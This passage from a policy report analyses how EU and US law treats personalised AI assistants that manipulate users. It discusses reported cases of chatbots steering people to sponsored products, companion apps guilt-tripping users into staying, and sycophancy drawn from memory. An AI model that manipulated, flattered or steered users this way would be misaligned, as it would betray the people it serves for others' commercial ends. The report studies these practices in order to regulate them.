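The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these words, though courts need not agree. In the Commission's view, a company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, because a model may learn manipulative tactics from its training data or from users' ratings. This covers the risk that Williams and Carroll simulated. Persuasion remains lawful if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe,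 lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also become significant as they add up over time.

The table applies these elements to four cases from the experiments and audits. The answers are judgements, not rulings.

| Case | Technique or exploited vulnerability | Distorted behaviour | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to push sponsored e-books | Probably | Probably | No |
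| Tutor that comments less on the arguments of English learners | No | Doubtful | Possible over several years |
| Assistant that promotes payday loans to someone in serious financial trouble | Yes, economic situation | Likely if the person borrows | Likely |
| Companion that pleads with users to stay | Probably | Yes | Only if the effects build up |

The e-book case fails on the last element, significant harm, because the worst outcome was a free book that readers were about as willing to keep as any other. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator could try adding up small losses across millions of customers. But if that were enough, the requirement that harm be "significant" would exclude very little of what a large company does.

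The case against the biased tutor fails at an earlier stage. Nobody designed it to influence a pupil's decisions, and withholding criticism affects what the pupil learns more than what they decide. The pupil may be young or disabled, but the tutor does not exploit that to gain anything. The answer would be different for a tutor that praised weak work to keep children using the app.

The Commission's guidelines give an example close to the payday loan case, in which an algorithm targets people in poor neighbourhoods with predatory financial products. The guidelines are less helpful to users of companion apps, because the Commission does not count loneliness as a specific social situation, on the grounds that anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits loneliness can therefore break only paragraph (a).

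Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if it involves both process harm and outcome harm, as Akbulut and colleagues use those terms. For example, the Commission considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because significant harm is unlikely. An assistant could therefore keep reminding the retired postal worker of his own funeral without breaking Article 5, even if he had never agreed to the reminders.

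### Educational AI before December 2027

The AI Act has a second set of rules, for high-risk uses of AI, that fits the biased tutor much better. High-risk uses include evaluating learning outcomes in schools, even when a school uses the results only to steer a pupil's learning. This plausibly covers a tutor that sets exercises based on earlier answers, and perhaps a tool that comments on essays. The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and adapting to an individual pupil will usually involve profiling.

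Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act also lets them use special category data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias under strict conditions. Without this data, a company cannot easily check whether its AI tutor treats ethnic groups differently.

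These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies asked for more time partly because the technical standards were late. The delay means more than another school year in which nobody has to run the tests that *Marked Pedagogies* ran.

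Article 5 already prohibits schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. This would stop an AI tutor from detecting frustration in a pupil's voice, but not from inferring it from the pupil's typed words.

Older equality law may also help. An EU directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in education, including indirect discrimination. Once a family presents evidence that suggests discrimination, the school has to prove there was none. That evidence is hard to get because a family sees only the comments its own child receives.

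### What consumer and platform law already covers

The sponsored e-book is easier to deal with under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law that does not require significant harm. A trader breaks it by hiding the commercial purpose of a message if this is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take. Since 2022, the directive has also banned unlabelled paid results in online searches. A trader using the chatbot that concealed its aim would therefore probably break the directive, even if the book was cheap. The version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels would probably be lawful, although most of its users still chose a sponsored book.

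The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals more directly with deceptive design. Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Platforms may not target adverts through profiling that uses special category data, or show any profiling-based adverts to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer at least one version of those recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

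But these rules may not cover conversations with an assistant. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, whereas a private chat goes to one person. Meta AI inside Facebook is part of a platform, but a separate chatbot app might not be. If ChatGPT's search function were classified as a very large search engine, OpenAI would have to assess risks and offer results without profiling. However, Article 25 does not apply to search engines, or to practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers.

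### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (DFA) to replace the 2005 directive. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old rules predate personalisation, influencer marketing and the attention economy. As a regulation, the DFA would apply directly in all 27 member states instead of through national laws. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, the law professor Christoph Busch calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years.

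Five of its articles bear directly on personalised assistants.

| Article | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | The DSA takes priority where both apply |
| 12 | Ban profiling-based adverts that target minors or use special category data | The trader must know with reasonable certainty that someone is a minor |
| 13 | Ban personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers | The trader must know with reasonable certainty that they are one |
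| 17 | Let consumers switch off addictive features | Adults may have to find the switch |
| 26 | Regulate agents that buy things for consumers | Financial services are exempt |

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 10 of the proposed act copies much of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface. This would include the owner of a standalone chatbot. The ban covers designs "likely to" manipulate, so a regulator would not have to show that anybody suffered significant harm. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* counts 62 practices on an accompanying blacklist, ten of them deceptive designs, such as presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law.

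It is unclear whether the sentences a chatbot writes count as part of an interface under Article 10. A pale grey "cancel" button clearly does. A chatbot that describes four books flatly and a sponsored one warmly is harder to classify, though the trader has arguably "operated" the interface in a manipulative way. If the final text does not settle this, Article 10 might not cover what chatbots write.

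The blacklist would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which might cover companion apps that plead with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the DFA would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore act against an app that keeps people talking even if they buy nothing. But the most effective tactic De Freitas and colleagues tested was a single hint that the app had more to say, which involves no repetition and need not be false.

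Article 12 would stop an assistant from using a remembered illness to choose an advert, but not a remembered fear of failure, which is not special category data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 does not include it.

Article 13 is also narrower than it first seems, because it covers only charging different people different prices. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, each flight cost the same for everybody, but the models recommended the expensive one more often to richer customers. Article 13 would not apply to this, because the models personalised the recommendation, not the price. Traders in the EU already have to tell consumers when they have used automated decisions to personalise a price, but they have no equivalent duty when they steer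 someone to a more expensive product.

Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover when the Commission handles a case that affects consumers across the EU. When national authorities pursue a case together, each country's maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) attributes the 6% fines to a separate enforcement reform. The two proposals depend on each other, since the reform would give the Commission its powers to investigate.

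None of this applies yet, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch and colleagues' collection gives 2030 as the latest date in the planned timetable.

### When an agent does the buying

Article 26 is written for agents such as Muse and Dots, which can shop for their users. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some (for example, those above a certain price), or let the agent buy without confirmation. They could change this setting at any time. Dolejš notes that the definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

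Article 26(4)(b) has a stricter rule for conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking where one funded by commissions would need confirmation. If Meta wanted to earn commissions through Muse, it would have to weigh them against interrupting users to get their confirmation.

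Companies may respond by making confirmation as quick and meaningless as clicking away a cookie notice. Disclosure alone also did little in the e-book experiments, but confirmation at least requires the user to act at the moment of payment. It would be more useful if the agent also had to show the best unsponsored option.

The exemption for financial services is a serious gap, because an agent that arranged a payday loan would fall outside Article 26. The AI Act would still apply in the worst cases, and so would ordinary consumer credit rules.

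An assistant that recommends a product but leaves the user to buy it elsewhere also seems to fall outside the article, because it concludes no contract. Only the general rules of consumer law would then apply, though the money and the influence involved may be the same.

### Two opposite complaints

Consumer advocates and technology companies both object to the DFA, sometimes to the same sentence in it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the blacklist in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, but thinks the proposal leaves users to protect themselves. Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use, but mostly just requires that users can turn them off. The Commission considered turning such features off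 by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

Her objection fits what happened with ChatGPT's memory, since most users in the 2025 field study did not know about the list they could have edited. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that people have to switch on themselves. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence about consumers in general. Some people like having an episode play automatically, so defaults could reasonably depend on the feature, with autoplay on and emotional pleas from a companion off.

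In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) attribute manipulative design to business models that profit from engagement and to companies having more power and information than users. If they are right, a company required to offer an off switch will still have an incentive to hide it.

Article 5(3) would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer by adding to the existing list of causes, such as age, any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal finds this too narrow because exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone vulnerable for a while, and companies can detect and use such moments. Maria was vulnerable for one evening before an exam, which might not be grave enough to count. Sibony and colleagues are more positive because the text at least recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances.

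*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge* (Peters, 2026) sets out the opposite concern, held by CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies. The association calls the definition vague and warns that companies might have to monitor users' behaviour to find out who is in distress. This concern is fair for a general duty to foresee vulnerability, but weaker for adverts and prices, because Articles 12 and 13 state that traders need not process extra personal data to identify minors or vulnerable people. An assistant that already stores a user's remark about debt would not have to look for signs of distress, so the rule could forbid it to use that remark to sell.

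CCIA Europe also objects that three existing laws cover much of the same ground, that several authorities would oversee similar conduct, and that the ban on repeated prompts might block useful reminders to switch on security features. A short exception would solve the last problem. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok raised the objection about existing law before the proposal appeared. That objection is partly right, since hiding a sponsorship is already illegal. But the DSA does not clearly cover private chats, and the 2005 directive requires authorities to make a case against each new design under general standards.

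The Commission estimates that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this includes the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from concert tickets to subscriptions, so it does not measure what the rules on AI alone would achieve.

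### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its most important general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

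An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as independent would probably be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 also lets the FTC act against companies that break some of their promises. OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If they did, the FTC could sue OpenAI for deceiving users, even though no statute requires it to keep adverts from influencing answers.

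Unfairness covers some cases that the AI Act does not, because the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If a chatbot cost each of ten million shoppers two dollars by steering them to worse products, the injury would be $20 million. Shoppers could hardly avoid it, since few people in the e-book experiments noticed the steering. But the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm alone does not usually make a practice unfair, so unfairness is difficult to use against an AI companion that wears people down with guilt but takes no money for it.

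In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports a further inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, which reportedly covers safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. These demands do not mean the FTC has found a violation.

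The FTC's powers to punish are also limited. For a first breach of Section 5, it can usually do no more than order the company to stop, and it can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision removed its main way of getting consumers' money back, although other statutes allow refunds and penalties for particular practices, such as misleading subscriptions.

### Credit, housing and schools

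American discrimination law is strict but covers only certain decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in selling and renting homes, and forbids estate agents from steering customers to different neighbourhoods because of race or sex.

The Gemini results in the 2025 field study are relevant to both laws, because women and men got different suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods. But Google was neither the lender nor the landlord. The credit rules extend to businesses that regularly refer customers to lenders, so they might cover an assistant that earns a fee for each card application. Their wording less clearly covers a general chatbot that only names five cards. For neighbourhoods, a court would have to decide whether leaving a district off a list makes homes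 there unavailable, when the user can find those homes in seconds through other sources.

In 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its algorithms used traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing adverts on Facebook. Meta dropped one targeting tool and agreed to build a system to even out who sees the adverts. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The changes to its advertising system mattered far more to users than the penalty, which was negligible for a company of Meta's size.

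Schools that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, sex or disability. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, families can sue over race under the main education statute only if they prove intentional discrimination. If a school's software gives Hispanic pupils less feedback on their reasoning, the school probably did not intend it. Federal agencies could act against unintended effects, but in April 2025 the president ordered them to make such cases a low priority.

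### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster than Congress, mainly after reports of suicides among teenagers who had used chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

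New York's law took effect two months earlier. It defines an AI companion partly by personalisation, as a system that remembers earlier conversations and preferences, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must respond to signs of self-harm and remind all users, not just minors, at least every three hours that the companion is not human. New York also requires shops to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.

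Connecticut also regulates companion chatbots, but its privacy law deals more directly with personalisation. That law bars targeted advertising to minors and restricts features designed to prolong their use of an online service.

These laws hardly affect the steering that De Freitas and colleagues found. Their chatbot kept people from leaving after 15 minutes, long before any reminder was due, and its tactics do not require users to believe it is human. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique also used in slot machines, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

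Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that such laws could become an unworkable patchwork. In her report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, she counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. She prefers disclosure of paid content, better parental controls and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps don't have to collect proof of everyone's age. She opposes age checks for all users and bans on targeted advertising, and she objects to what she calls scapegoating sycophancy.

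The device setting is a good idea because it protects children without making adults hand over identity documents. The argument against letting states set different rules is weaker so far. A company can meet both California's and New York's reminder rules by sending every user a reminder every three hours. Real conflicts would arise if states defined a companion differently or required incompatible designs, and small companies would find these hardest to handle. But only Congress can set a single standard, and blocking state laws before it does would leave most users with only Section 5.

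Calling sycophancy a scapegoat also underrates the evidence from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Ambrose's argument is stronger if the point is that legislators cannot easily define sycophancy. A law would have to separate flattery from honest agreement, and it would be no improvement if companies avoided fines by making their chatbots criticise users.

### What regulators have punished so far

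Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in 2023 over risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka, the American company behind the app, €5 million for breaking the GDPR. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks, but the case did not cover whether Replika manipulated anyone.

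Other large penalties follow the same pattern. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The fine was partly for deceptive design, because X sold the blue tick that users had learned to read as proof of identity. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion after the FTC accused it of signing people up to its Prime subscription without proper consent and making it hard to cancel.

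An investigator can document a missing age check or a misleading button with a few screenshots. Manipulation in conversation is harder to prove because it differs for every user and depends on the data the model has about them. An authority would need thousands of real conversations or a controlled test, plus evidence that the messages changed what people did. Article 5 of the AI Act may therefore do more to make companies test their own systems than to produce fines.

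### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers must put their clients' interests before their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that collect personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their proposed duty would bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

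The duty suits assistants better than it suited social networks, because an assistant gives advice and acts for its user. It would also avoid some problems of the AI Act, such as the need to prove significant harm. A client whose lawyer secretly takes money from the other side does not have to prove such harm. The same rule would cover the sponsored e-book, the overpriced flight and the payday loan, whichever tactic the chatbot used. Legal 500 describes the DFA's rule on paid agents as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, though a true duty would often forbid the conflict instead of only requiring its disclosure.

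Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to information fiduciary duties in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business funded by advertising cannot put its users' interests first without giving up much of its income. Doctors face conflicts of interest occasionally, but an advertising company's business model depends on one. This is a strong argument against relying on a vague duty, though it could equally support a strict one if legislators are willing to make some business models less profitable.

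A harder problem is deciding what a user's best interests are. An assistant that tells a user to apologise after a quarrel may serve them better than one that takes their side, even though taking their side may seem more loyal. A broad duty of loyalty could also justify manipulating users for their own good, such as frightening the postal worker into quitting. Loyalty should therefore include respect for a person's decisions, as it does for lawyers, who may advise against a plea but may not enter one the client has refused.

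A duty of loyalty would not stop stereotyping either. The tutor that withholds hard criticism from an English learner has no conflict of interest, and may do so because its training rewarded kindness. That is a failure of competence, which the law usually handles through a separate duty of care.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could ban assistants from letting payment affect their recommendations, except in clearly separate adverts, and from using anything a user has confided in order to sell to them. Companies could hardly argue that the first part is impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic already promise it. Regulators would still have to test the answers themselves.

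### Harms that no rule clearly reaches

The largest gap in the law is probably that it doesn't address assistants agreeing with users more because of memory. If an assistant sides with a user in a family quarrel because it has read a profile of them, it has sold nothing and may not have lied. The harm, such as an apology never made, is real but too small and personal for Article 5 or the FTC. The DFA applies only to commercial practices, and even its rule on addictive features would only let users turn them off, which they may see no reason to do.

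The law also does not require a general chatbot to tell two smokers about the same treatments if one is a pharmacist and the other a postal worker. Expertise is not a protected trait, and the strict rules on medical devices depend on whether the maker intends the product for medical use, a claim that makers of general assistants avoid. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They could help someone injured by a defective health assistant, but a smoker would struggle to prove that the assistant's failure to mention one drug caused their cancer.

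Some gaps in the law are sensible. A law against suggesting different films or haircuts to women and men would need heavy policing to prevent very little harm, and would also ban suggestions people want. It is harder to defend the lack of protection for people who receive worse advice because of how they write or what they last talked about. A chatbot that gives a lower salary figure to someone who has been discussing job applications does not use a protected trait, and employment law applies to the employer rather than the adviser.

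Maria would have few grounds for a legal complaint. Nobody paid for the recommendation, the algebra refresher was a real course, and a general assistant outside a school is not a high-risk educational system under the AI Act. If she suspected that the assistant's estimate of her maths ability was lower because of her name, she could not rely on the EU's directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services, because it excludes education. She could have her remark about stress deleted under the GDPR, but the guess from her name may never have been stored.
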